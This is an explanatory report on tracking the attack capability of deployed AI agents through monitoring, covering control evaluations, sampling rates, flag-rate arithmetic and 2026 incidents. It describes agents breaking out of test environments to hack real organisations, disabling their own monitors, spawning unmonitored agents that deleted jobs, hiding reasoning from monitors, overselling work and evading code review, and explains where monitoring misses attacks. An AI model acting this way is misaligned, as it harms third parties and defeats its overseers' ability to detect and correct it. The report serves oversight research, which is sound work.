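# Detecting rising attack capability in deployed AI models from monitoring data

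## Why a deployed model's capability can rise, and what is watched

Detecting rising attack capability means finding out whether an AI model already in use has become more capable of attacks. An attack is a deliberate harmful action by the model against the interests of its operators, such as sabotaging safety research or leaving a hidden weakness in code. The evidence comes from records of the model's work and from tests that operators run alongside that work. The concern is mainly with AI agents, which are models that write code, run commands and handle files over many steps with little supervision. Developers test for attack capability before release, but what a model can do depends on more than its weights (the numbers set by training). After release, operators continue to connect new tools, rewrite the instructions and allow more computing time.

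### AI control and why its tests go stale

AI control is the branch of safety work that depends most directly on the answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a set of safeguards that prevent harm even if the model is working against its overseers. The simplest safeguard is a monitor, usually another AI model, that reads records of the work and rates how suspicious they are. Developers test the safeguards with a control evaluation, in which a human red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) plays the role of the model and tries to cause harm despite the safeguards.

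A pass means that the safeguards held against that red team. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) therefore asks for evidence that the red team was at least as good at subverting the safeguards as a misaligned model could be, and that the safeguards will probably do no worse in deployment than in testing. The first condition can stop being true even if nobody changes the safeguards. Suppose testers with a file editor and an hour per attempt got nothing past the monitor. Some months later, the same model has a code interpreter, notes from earlier sessions and ten hours per task. The old result still holds for an attacker with a file editor and an hour, but nobody has tested the safeguards against the model as it now runs.

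A better monitor can recover some of the detection accuracy lost when the monitored model improves. In experiments that the evaluation organisation METR describes in its *Progress Report* (2026), detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the model it watched. But a company that does not know the monitored model has improved has little reason to upgrade the monitor.

### Capability, propensity and harm

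Effective capability is what a model can do with the tools, instructions and computing budget it has in deployment. Attack capability is the part of effective capability that matters for carrying out an attack and keeping it unnoticed.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues make a finer distinction in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any tools and access. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with its current access. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining further access through its own actions. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find a calculator there. Effective capability is closest to contextual capability, but for attacks it must also include reachable capabilities, since a model trying to cause harm could use tools beyond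 those its operators gave it.

Propensity is how often a model attempts an attack when it has the chance. Either propensity or capability can rise while the other stays low, and harm depends on both, as well as on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) bases its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview on this distinction, since the model must both attempt a harmful action and succeed at it. METR sorted its evidence in much the same way, into means, motive and opportunity, when it assessed AI agents inside four large developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

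A year without visible harm is therefore weak evidence about capability. The model may have been too weak to attack, capable but not inclined to attack, or capable and hostile but stopped by safeguards. It may also have attacked without anyone noticing.

### How the same model gets better

A post-deployment elicitation gain is a rise in effective capability after release that comes from better use of the same model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed had estimated gains above 5, and some above 20. They ran no experiments, had low confidence in each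 figure, and warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not equivalent to five times the training compute in general.

The gains arise in several ways:

- Tools. A browser or a calculator supplies what the weights lack. Davidson and colleagues cite Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with training in the use of a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute.
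- Agent software, also known as a scaffold or harness. This is the program around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools and carries results from one step to the next. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software problems depending on the agent software around it. Instructions belong here too. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no hacking skill of its own may show some once its prompt contains the manual for a hacking tool.
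- Computing time per task. The model can reason for longer, check its work and try again.
- Memory. Notes carry over from one session to another. In a component-by-component test by Lin and colleagues, which *Harness Engineering* (2026) summarises, long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and tools 3.3, while a new system prompt alone made results slightly worse.
- Several agents working together. A model hands parts of a task to copies of itself. Davidson and colleagues put one agent program from this broad family at a compute-equivalent gain above 10 on a coding test, for about 80 times the running cost.
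- Light further training, or fine-tuning. It does alter the weights, so it sits at the edge of the definition, but it is cheap enough to happen often: typically under 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes under 0.01%.

The best recent measurement is of the effect of computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave the same models far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points (plus or minus 11.0, on only 12 problems). Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, but in half the runs the models were told whether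 an answer was right. Without this help, the gain was 8.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. So there is no general rule for how much capability rises with computing time.

The hacking exercises matter most for attack capability. On 71 of these exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. A test with a smaller token budget would have understated the capability of all ten, and the experiment did not show where the improvement levels off.

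Some of these gains shrink as models improve. In *HarnessX* (2026), automatic rewriting of the agent software raised success in 14 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark, by 14.5% on average, and the stronger models gained less, presumably because they had fewer weaknesses for software to repair. Gains from computing time show the opposite trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores and solved harder tasks at large budgets. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports experiments in which a stronger model built agent software that improved a weaker model with no change to its weights. A company's latest release may therefore raise the effective capability of the models it already has in service.

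Average success rates also don't show whether a model is succeeding more often at tasks it could already do or succeeding at new ones. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with original and improved agent software, up to 128 times per task. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the improved software raised success on a single attempt by 25 percentage points. With 64 attempts allowed, the advantage shrank to 3 points, so the model had mostly become more reliable at cases it could already solve occasionally. By contrast, on a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original software used the question itself as its second search and never found the necessary text in 128 runs. The improved version searched for the name it had just found, which led it to the text in 125 runs and the correct answer in 122.

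Kim and colleagues reserve "elicitation" for the gain in reliability and call the other kind of gain "expansion"; a post-deployment elicitation gain can be either. A gain in reliability alone can still be harmful, because it leaves a monitor fewer attempts to catch. A model that succeeds at an attack one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, and a monitor that catches three attempts in four would catch seven or eight of them. At eight successes in ten, the model needs one or two attempts, and the monitor catches fewer than one on average.

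Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one thought dangerous, to leave room for later gains. How wide the buffer needs to be depends on how soon the operators would notice the model's capability rising into it.

### From a record to a human reviewer

Suppose an agent spends an afternoon repairing a data-processing program. The full record of that task, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results, is called a trajectory. If the trajectory falls within the share of work that the company monitors, the monitor scores how suspicious it is, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set a threshold of 0.7, so the system flags the trajectory for review. (Scales and thresholds differ between systems.) Another automatic filter often narrows down the flagged trajectories before a person sees them, because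 there are more than people can read. At Anthropic in April 2026, researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. The reviewer then decides whether the behaviour is worrying and whether to escalate it.

All of this monitoring usually happens after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this offline monitoring. Some systems intervene earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for certain test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs.

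Invented counts for one month make the standard measures concrete. The number of attacks is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic readable.

| | Harmless | Attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100,000 | 50 | 100,050 |
| Read by the monitor | 80,000 | 40 | 80,040 |
| Flagged | 800 | 30 | 830 |

Coverage is the fraction of all trajectories that the monitor reads, 80,040 out of 100,050, or 80%. Recall is the fraction of monitored attacks that the monitor flags, 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless monitored trajectories that it flags, 800 out of 80,000, or 1%. The flag rate is the fraction of all monitored trajectories that it flags, 830 out of 80,040, or a little over 1%.

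Recall leaves out the ten attacks that the monitor never read. If attacks are as likely to be monitored as other work, the chance that an attack is flagged is coverage times recall, 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. A flagged attack may still not reach a human reviewer. Only 30 of the 830 flags are attacks, so a reviewer who picked 50 flags at random would find about two attacks on average. The filter has to do better than that, but it can also discard attacks. GovAI therefore recommends that companies report how many constructed attacks reach human review, as well as how many the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also send more harmless work to the same few reviewers.

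The company sees only part of the table. It knows the total number of trajectories, the number that the monitor read and the number of flags. It doesn't know how many trajectories were attacks and how many were harmless work, except among the flags that people have reviewed. Companies therefore estimate recall on attacks that they construct themselves, and the estimate applies to real attacks only to the extent that the constructed ones resemble them.

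### Passive and active signals

Suspicion scores and flags from ordinary work are passive signals, because operators only observe what the model would do anyway. To get an active signal, operators deliberately put something into the system and observe the response. There are four main kinds of active signal.

- A honeypot is a harmless but tempting opportunity, which operators place before a model to see whether it takes it. It bears on propensity.
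- A canary task is a fixed task that operators give repeatedly in deployment. A change in the success rate signals a change in effective capability.
- A planted attack is a constructed record of an attack that operators put through the monitoring system to see whether anyone notices. It measures the monitor and the reviewers.
- A capability probe is a dedicated test, rerun on a schedule, of what the model can do when testers push it to do its best.

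Passive signals are more realistic than tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic argues that data from real internal use are immune to this problem, but concedes that ordinary work may be less varied and less adversarial than a designed test, so behaviour that appears only in extreme situations may not show up.

A more basic limit on tracking capability is that flags can reveal an attack only when the model attempts one. If a model becomes much better at attacking but has no tendency to attack, its suspicion scores may not change. Canary tasks and capability probes do not depend on attempted attacks, but they measure only the skills their designers included.

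### A tool given this week

Suppose a model learned to use a browser in training but has worked without internet access since spring. On Monday, its operators give it a browser.

Sharkey and colleagues use nearly this example. The model's absolute capabilities are the same on Monday as on Sunday, but its contextual and reachable capabilities have grown. By the definitions above, its effective capability has risen through a post-deployment elicitation gain. Because the model itself has not changed, a capability probe with a browser attached would have predicted this rise in spring. The safeguards, however, have to work for the model and its browser together. If the red team also had a browser, this change alone does not invalidate the control evaluation; otherwise, the evaluation no longer covers the model in use.

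The absence of web attacks before Monday is not evidence about the model's propensity to attack, because it had no opportunity to attack that way. For the same reason, an attempt on Tuesday would not show that its propensity had changed. Anthropic describes a deliberately misaligned test model whose harmful behaviour did not appear in the company's existing pattern of internal use, but could have appeared with a new tool or new agent software.

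The signals would react differently. Suspicion scores might jump on Monday because the records now contain web requests, which may be unlike the monitor's usual input. The model might go from always failing a canary task that needs a browser to often passing it, while its results on a task that needs no browser would stay level. The easiest evidence to obtain is the decision to add the browser, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever developers propose to widen a system's access. That works for a browser because somebody has to switch it on. But a larger token budget or a better prompt can build up through dozens of small edits by different teams, none of them big enough to trigger an audit.

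## What AI companies monitor and how gaps came to light

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how they monitor their own agents, including how much of the agents' work the monitors read and how little of it reaches a person. Several incidents in 2026 then served as unplanned tests of this monitoring, and in most of them something other than the monitor raised the alarm.

### OpenAI's coding agents

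In March 2026, OpenAI described the system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The system used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time, to read everything an agent saw and did, along with its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

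By then the system had run for five months and read tens of millions of trajectories, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden goals. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. That is one alert per 20,000 trajectories if the monitor read 20 million, or one per 50,000 if it read 50 million. The rate for ordinary work must be lower, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how many alerts came from tests.

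OpenAI's one piece of evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. That is reassuring about conspicuous behaviour. But employees would not have reported an attack too subtle for them to notice while working with the agent, so the comparison provides little evidence about recall on hidden attacks. That recall is unknown, and it heavily affects how much can be concluded from five months without a top-severity alert.

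The 99.9% figure also covered only coding agents. OpenAI's most serious incident of the year happened in training runs and cybersecurity tests, where monitoring was weaker. OpenAI has since widened the system. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of all internal work in which Astra models use tools, with alerts that page people who can stop a job. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply. It also added a similar monitor to all customer work that involves tool use by Astra, which was its most capable release when it came out in September. The AI commentator thezvi recounts that OpenAI also took a misaligned internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards.

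Monitoring has become harder in one respect since March. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought therefore has less evidence to use, even if it covers every trajectory.

### What Anthropic samples

Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal traffic in full and only small samples of others. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists several layers of protection, including automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code (the company's coding agent), checks on proposed changes to shared code, security monitoring, and staff observations from everyday use. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible".

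Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* based that rating partly on the absence of warning signs. The company reasoned that wide use of earlier models would probably have exposed any consistent pursuit of harmful goals. It conceded that a model could in principle hide such goals for many months, but thought this very unlikely for current models.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors read:

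| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | The response only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The response only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
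| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These rates seem to apply to single responses and tool calls, so they don't measure coverage as a fraction of trajectories. The difference matters most for brief attacks. If the harmful part of a task takes five calls and the monitor samples each call independently, a 25% rate gives a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of sampling at least one of them. A 0.2% rate gives about a 1% chance (1 − 0.998⁵).

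A monitor that samples calls is more likely to see part of a long task than a short one. If an agent makes 500 calls, a monitor sampling 0.2% of them has a 63% chance of reading at least one. At 0.02%, the chance is just under 10%. The prompt for a late call also usually contains the earlier steps, so a single sampled call can reveal much of the task. This is presumably why about half of all the text from agent software reaches the prompt-and-response monitor at some point, although that monitor samples only a quarter of the significant tool calls.

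After a second automatic stage, about 50 trajectories a week still reach researchers, as in April. If the researchers only have time to read about 50, that number doesn't show whether suspicious behaviour is becoming more common. For example, if the monitor produced 1,000 flags in one week and 2,000 in the next, the researchers would read 50 both times and the automatic stage would discard the rest.

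There is little evidence on how well the whole chain works. In April, Anthropic corrected its description of a test of the monitoring system to say that the testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. According to the commentary on the August report, a METR staff member spent three weeks probing the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

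Human review can fail too. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Those reviewers were judging training tasks, not agent trajectories, but both jobs require a person to decide quickly whether an automatic warning is real.

### Incidents where the sampling was thinnest

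In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The commentary attributes the change mainly to tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of these 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

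All the incidents behind the new rating occurred in the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. The company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating as a precaution because of information from an outside tester. It had not yet read the institute's transcripts when it published the report.

The sampling rates reflected poor judgement about where the risk lay. Models with their safeguards removed were carrying out hacking tasks, yet the monitor checked only one in 500 of their calls, a far lower rate than for ordinary coding work.

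### A later search of 141,006 runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six of these runs, which made up three incidents. The test environments should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

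The search found suspicious transcripts on the first day and all three incidents by the second. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, but Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

The six runs made up one run in about 23,500, and reviewing a random 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic found them because it knew what to look for and searched every run it had identified as relevant.

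Anthropic offers the reassurance that it would notice from its logs if its models were badly misbehaving. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic did not notice these incidents until the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to the monitoring of tests. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

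In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

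Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors that can block an action before it happens caught them reliably. New offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, caught two of the three but missed the most worrying one because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Reading every transcript would not have solved this problem, because the monitors failed to flag a transcript they had read.

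### A warning that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw part of the problem almost two months before the company understood it. Beginning on 12 May, agents in training runs found ways to communicate with one another without permission. In late May, the team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day and repaired the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant their colleagues' observations in May were.

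The agents got out again and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert about unusual account activity prompted OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, 69 days after the first unauthorised message, OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in.

More coverage would have helped, and OpenAI has since added it. But the company already had a usable signal from the May observation, which didn't reach anyone who understood its importance. The July outage was a second signal, and the security team treated it as a fault to repair. Coverage and recall don't measure whether signals reach the right people, so a company could score high on both and still miss an attack because one team didn't tell another what it had seen.

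### When there is no record

Another incident in Anthropic's August report left no transcripts to search, because Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started more agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs, and staff discovered the agents because those jobs were gone.

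Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The agent's intent matters for tracking attack capability because a deliberate deletion would be evidence about both propensity and skill, rather than evidence of carelessness. An agent that did less visible damage might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

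A longer gap affected safeguards against misuse by people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so a chart of flags from this traffic would have shown zero for eleven months, whatever the contractors asked. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could later run a newer classifier over them. Excluding deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

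The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so a lack of alerts can mean that data is missing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI plans to close this gap by requiring a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of work, and by automatically shutting down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

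Operators can guard against this kind of error simply by counting trajectories independently of the monitor, for example from billing or computing records. If agents completed 50,000 trajectories in a week and the monitor scored 30,000, the operators know that 20,000 are missing. Without the independent count, they could mistake the gap for low activity.

### What the records lack for tracking capability

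The published figures are mostly totals or snapshots, and a total can hide a trend. OpenAI's 1,000 or so moderate alerts over five months could have come at 200 a month or risen steadily from 50 in the first month to 350 in the fifth. A rise like that would need an explanation. To interpret either pattern, a reader would need the number of trajectories monitored each month, the number of alerts that came from deliberate tests, and the periods when monitoring was down.

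To track the figures over time, the severity categories also have to keep the same meaning. In March, OpenAI counted alerts of "highest" and "moderate" severity. In the Astra system card, it compared flags for "higher-severity" misaligned behaviour. By October, press reports were using its internal label P0, which Help Net Security describes as the top level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Without a published conversion between these scales, outsiders cannot combine the figures into one series.

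Even one company's view of an event can change. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. That reassessment would have raised a monthly count of misalignment incidents, although the models had done nothing new.

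The monitor also changes. Anthropic's August figures involve two, one built on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on Opus 4.8, and OpenAI described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model it was using for monitoring at the time. A better monitor can produce more flags from the same behaviour. OpenAI said in March that it also scored each trajectory with other monitors, including older models. If it has left one of these unchanged, that monitor's scores could provide a more consistent series, but the published totals do not separate results by monitor.

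OpenAI has published one comparison of models on matched tasks. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in the tasks cannot explain this gap. But Astra also reveals less in its chain of thought, so some of the gap could come from monitoring missing more of its misaligned behaviour. The comparison also covers each model at only one time, so it cannot show whether either became more capable after release.

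Companies can partly correct for changes in a monitor by running a single version over old records. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI improved a monitor with hindsight and ran it over records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them had become more frequent as the run went on. The model's weights were changing during the run, but the same method would work for a deployed model.

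Running a new monitor on old traffic would require the company to have kept the records. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. Until now, customers with zero-retention agreements have not allowed it to keep data that long. But if the company deletes the data after 30 days, a monitor built in October could be run on traffic from September but not from the spring.

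## What a change in the flag rate says about capability

Suppose a company's monitor raises 108 flags one month and 128 the next. The model's attack capability may have grown, but agents may also have done more work, the monitor may have read a larger share of it, or more harmless tasks may have looked odd. A short equation separates these contributions.

### The flag-rate equation

Agents complete n trajectories in a month, and the monitor reads a fraction c of them (the coverage). A fraction p of all trajectories are attacks. If the monitor is as likely to read an attack as any other trajectory, it reads ncp attacks and nc(1 − p) other trajectories. It flags a fraction r of the attacks (the recall) and a fraction f of the rest (the false-positive rate). Adding the two gives the expected number of flags, F:

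F = nc[pr + (1 − p)f]

Dividing by nc gives the flag rate, pr + (1 − p)f, which doesn't depend on how much work the agents did or how much of it the monitor read.

Everything that isn't an attack counts towards f here, including careless work that deserved a flag. The equation also assumes equal coverage of attacks and other work. When coverage differs, as it did with Anthropic's thinly sampled hacking tests, attacks and other work need separate values of c.

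Suppose a month has 1,000,000 trajectories, full coverage and one attack per 100,000 trajectories (p = 0.00001). The monitor has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 (f = 0.0001). It flags 8 of the 10 attacks and about 100 of the other 999,990 trajectories, for a total of about 108 flags. The table compares this month with four variations on it.

| | Attacks | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Other work flagged | All flags | Attacks missed |
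|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 10 | 0.8 | 0.0100% | 8 | 100 | 108 | 2 |
| More attacks, harder to detect | 40 | 0.2 | 0.0100% | 8 | 100 | 108 | 32 |
| Same attacks, harder to detect | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0100% | 2 | 100 | 102 | 8 |
| More odd-looking harmless work | 10 | 0.8 | 0.0120% | 8 | 120 | 128 | 2 |
| More attacks, less odd-looking work | 30 | 0.8 | 0.0084% | 24 | 84 | 108 | 6 |

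When attacks quadruple and recall falls to 0.2, the total number of flags stays at 108 while missed attacks rise from 2 to 32. Reviewers who read every flag would not notice the change, because they would find 8 attacks in both months. The attack fraction and the recall affect the flag count only through their product, so separating them requires information beyond the flags, such as an independent estimate of recall. If the monitor catches 20% of realistic planted attacks, 8 flagged attacks imply about 40 attempts, compared with about 10 if it catches 80%.

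If the model gets better only at concealment, the count falls from 108 to 102, which would look like a small improvement on a chart.

Harmless work accounts for 100 of the 108 flags in the starting month, so the total is much more sensitive to the false-positive rate, f, than to the number of attacks. If f rises by a fifth, the count reaches 128 with no increase in attacks. Doubling the number of attacks at the same recall adds 8 flags, the same as an 8% rise in f. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 10.

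### Where capability enters

Greater attack capability can raise p, because it puts new attacks within reach and because a model that expects to fail may not try.

Greater capability can lower r, because a more skilled attacker leaves less for the monitor to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to do so in tests.

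Greater capability can also raise f, because people give stronger models longer and stranger assignments, with wider access, and a monitor may have seen little similar work. OpenAI has some evidence on the effect of length from tests of its always-on agents, called dots, which run on Astra. Each test gave an agent a chain of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often shifted without anyone saying so. The agent moderately overstepped those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, and editing a shared document without being asked is not an attack. But a sensitive monitor would flag many of these runs, so longer assignments would raise the flag rate even if the model and its tools stayed the same.

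f can also fall, since a more capable model may make fewer clumsy mistakes that look suspicious. The equation therefore doesn't predict, in general, whether flags rise or fall as attack capability grows.

### If flags rise

Anyone who concludes from a rise in flags that attack capability has risen relies on five premises.

1. The flag rate rose as well as the number of flags. Otherwise, more traffic or wider coverage could explain the increase. Dividing by the number of monitored trajectories deals with this.
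2. The agents were doing the same kinds of work. A company that moves its agents from writing documentation to managing servers will probably see more flags on the first day.
3. The monitor applied the same standard. A new monitor, a revised prompt or a lower threshold can raise the count, as can slower drift in how a monitor scores.
4. The additional flags were attacks. They could be unusual harmless work. If the company counts only the flags that its reviewers confirm, the reviewers may have become stricter, or may have had time to read more.
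5. Attacks became more common because the model became more capable. Its propensity could have changed instead.

The fifth premise is hard to check because small changes in instructions can change behaviour a lot. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI published the results. Without instructions on whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With instructions that ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The attack fraction differed by a factor of 30, although the model's skills were the same. A company that deleted one sentence from its standard instructions could see a similar rise in attacks and mistake it for a gain in capability.

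The content of flagged trajectories can be better evidence of new capability than their number. If one shows the model completing a difficult step that it had always failed in tests, the model can now do that step, regardless of the flag rate. Thirty more flags for clumsy attempts of a familiar kind would be weaker evidence.

### If flags stay level

Level flags indicate level capability only if a more capable model would attempt more attacks, the monitor would read those attempts and flag the same share of them as before, and nothing else reduced the flags at the same time. A model with no inclination to attack won't attempt more attacks as it becomes more capable. In the last row of the table, attacks triple, but routine work replaces some of the odder tasks, and the total is again 108. The count of confirmed cases can also stay level because reviewers, like Anthropic's researchers, have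 a fixed amount of time.

A level flag rate is harder to interpret than a rising one. When the rate rises, most of the rival explanations don't involve capability, and a company can check many of them in its own records of traffic, software versions and review decisions. When the rate stays level, a capability gain may itself be the reason, because a model that is better at concealment lowers the monitor's recall. A level rate is therefore stronger evidence against gains that don't help with concealment, such as faster coding, than against gains that do, which would worry the company most.

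### The same judge on two sources of traffic

A change in the kind of work can affect the flag rate more than any plausible change in the model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two kinds of misbehaviour. "Overselling" meant leading the user to think that the work was more complete or better tested than the record supported. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening a check on the work, such as a required code review, without the user's permission. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, judged each session against a detailed rubric and rated a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

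Some of the sessions came from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

| Share of sessions | Public dataset | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Monitor evasion of any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Overselling of any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |

The judge and the rubrics were the same for both sources, so a change of monitor cannot explain the gap. The gap is also not good evidence that Transluce's agents were less capable. One user in the public dataset, *SWE-chat* (2026), accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half of the total. Transluce suggests that this person's sessions may have stood out because they contained explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents something to evade. Many other sessions required no review. *SWE-chat* also covers only developers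 who chose to publish their session logs, and these early adopters may not be typical.

A shift in the mix between two such sources can produce a convincing trend. Suppose 10% of a company's traffic resembles the public sessions and 90% resembles Transluce's. At the rates in the table, the judge would flag some kind of monitor evasion in 2.1% of sessions. If the share resembling the public sessions grew to 20%, the rate would rise by two-thirds, to 3.5%, even though the agents behaved exactly as before in each kind of work.

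Comparisons between models have the same problem. The judge found monitor evasion in 6.0% of the public sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.0% of those with Claude Opus 4.6. People used the models for different tasks, so Transluce warns against concluding that the newer model was nearly three times as prone to evasion. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks.

In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from the same public dataset. They counted an episode of misalignment whenever a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. Sessions inside a code editor had 0.132 episodes per developer message, compared with 0.051 at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks. The rate of episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of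 explicit instructions and inaccurate reports by the agent made up a growing share of them.

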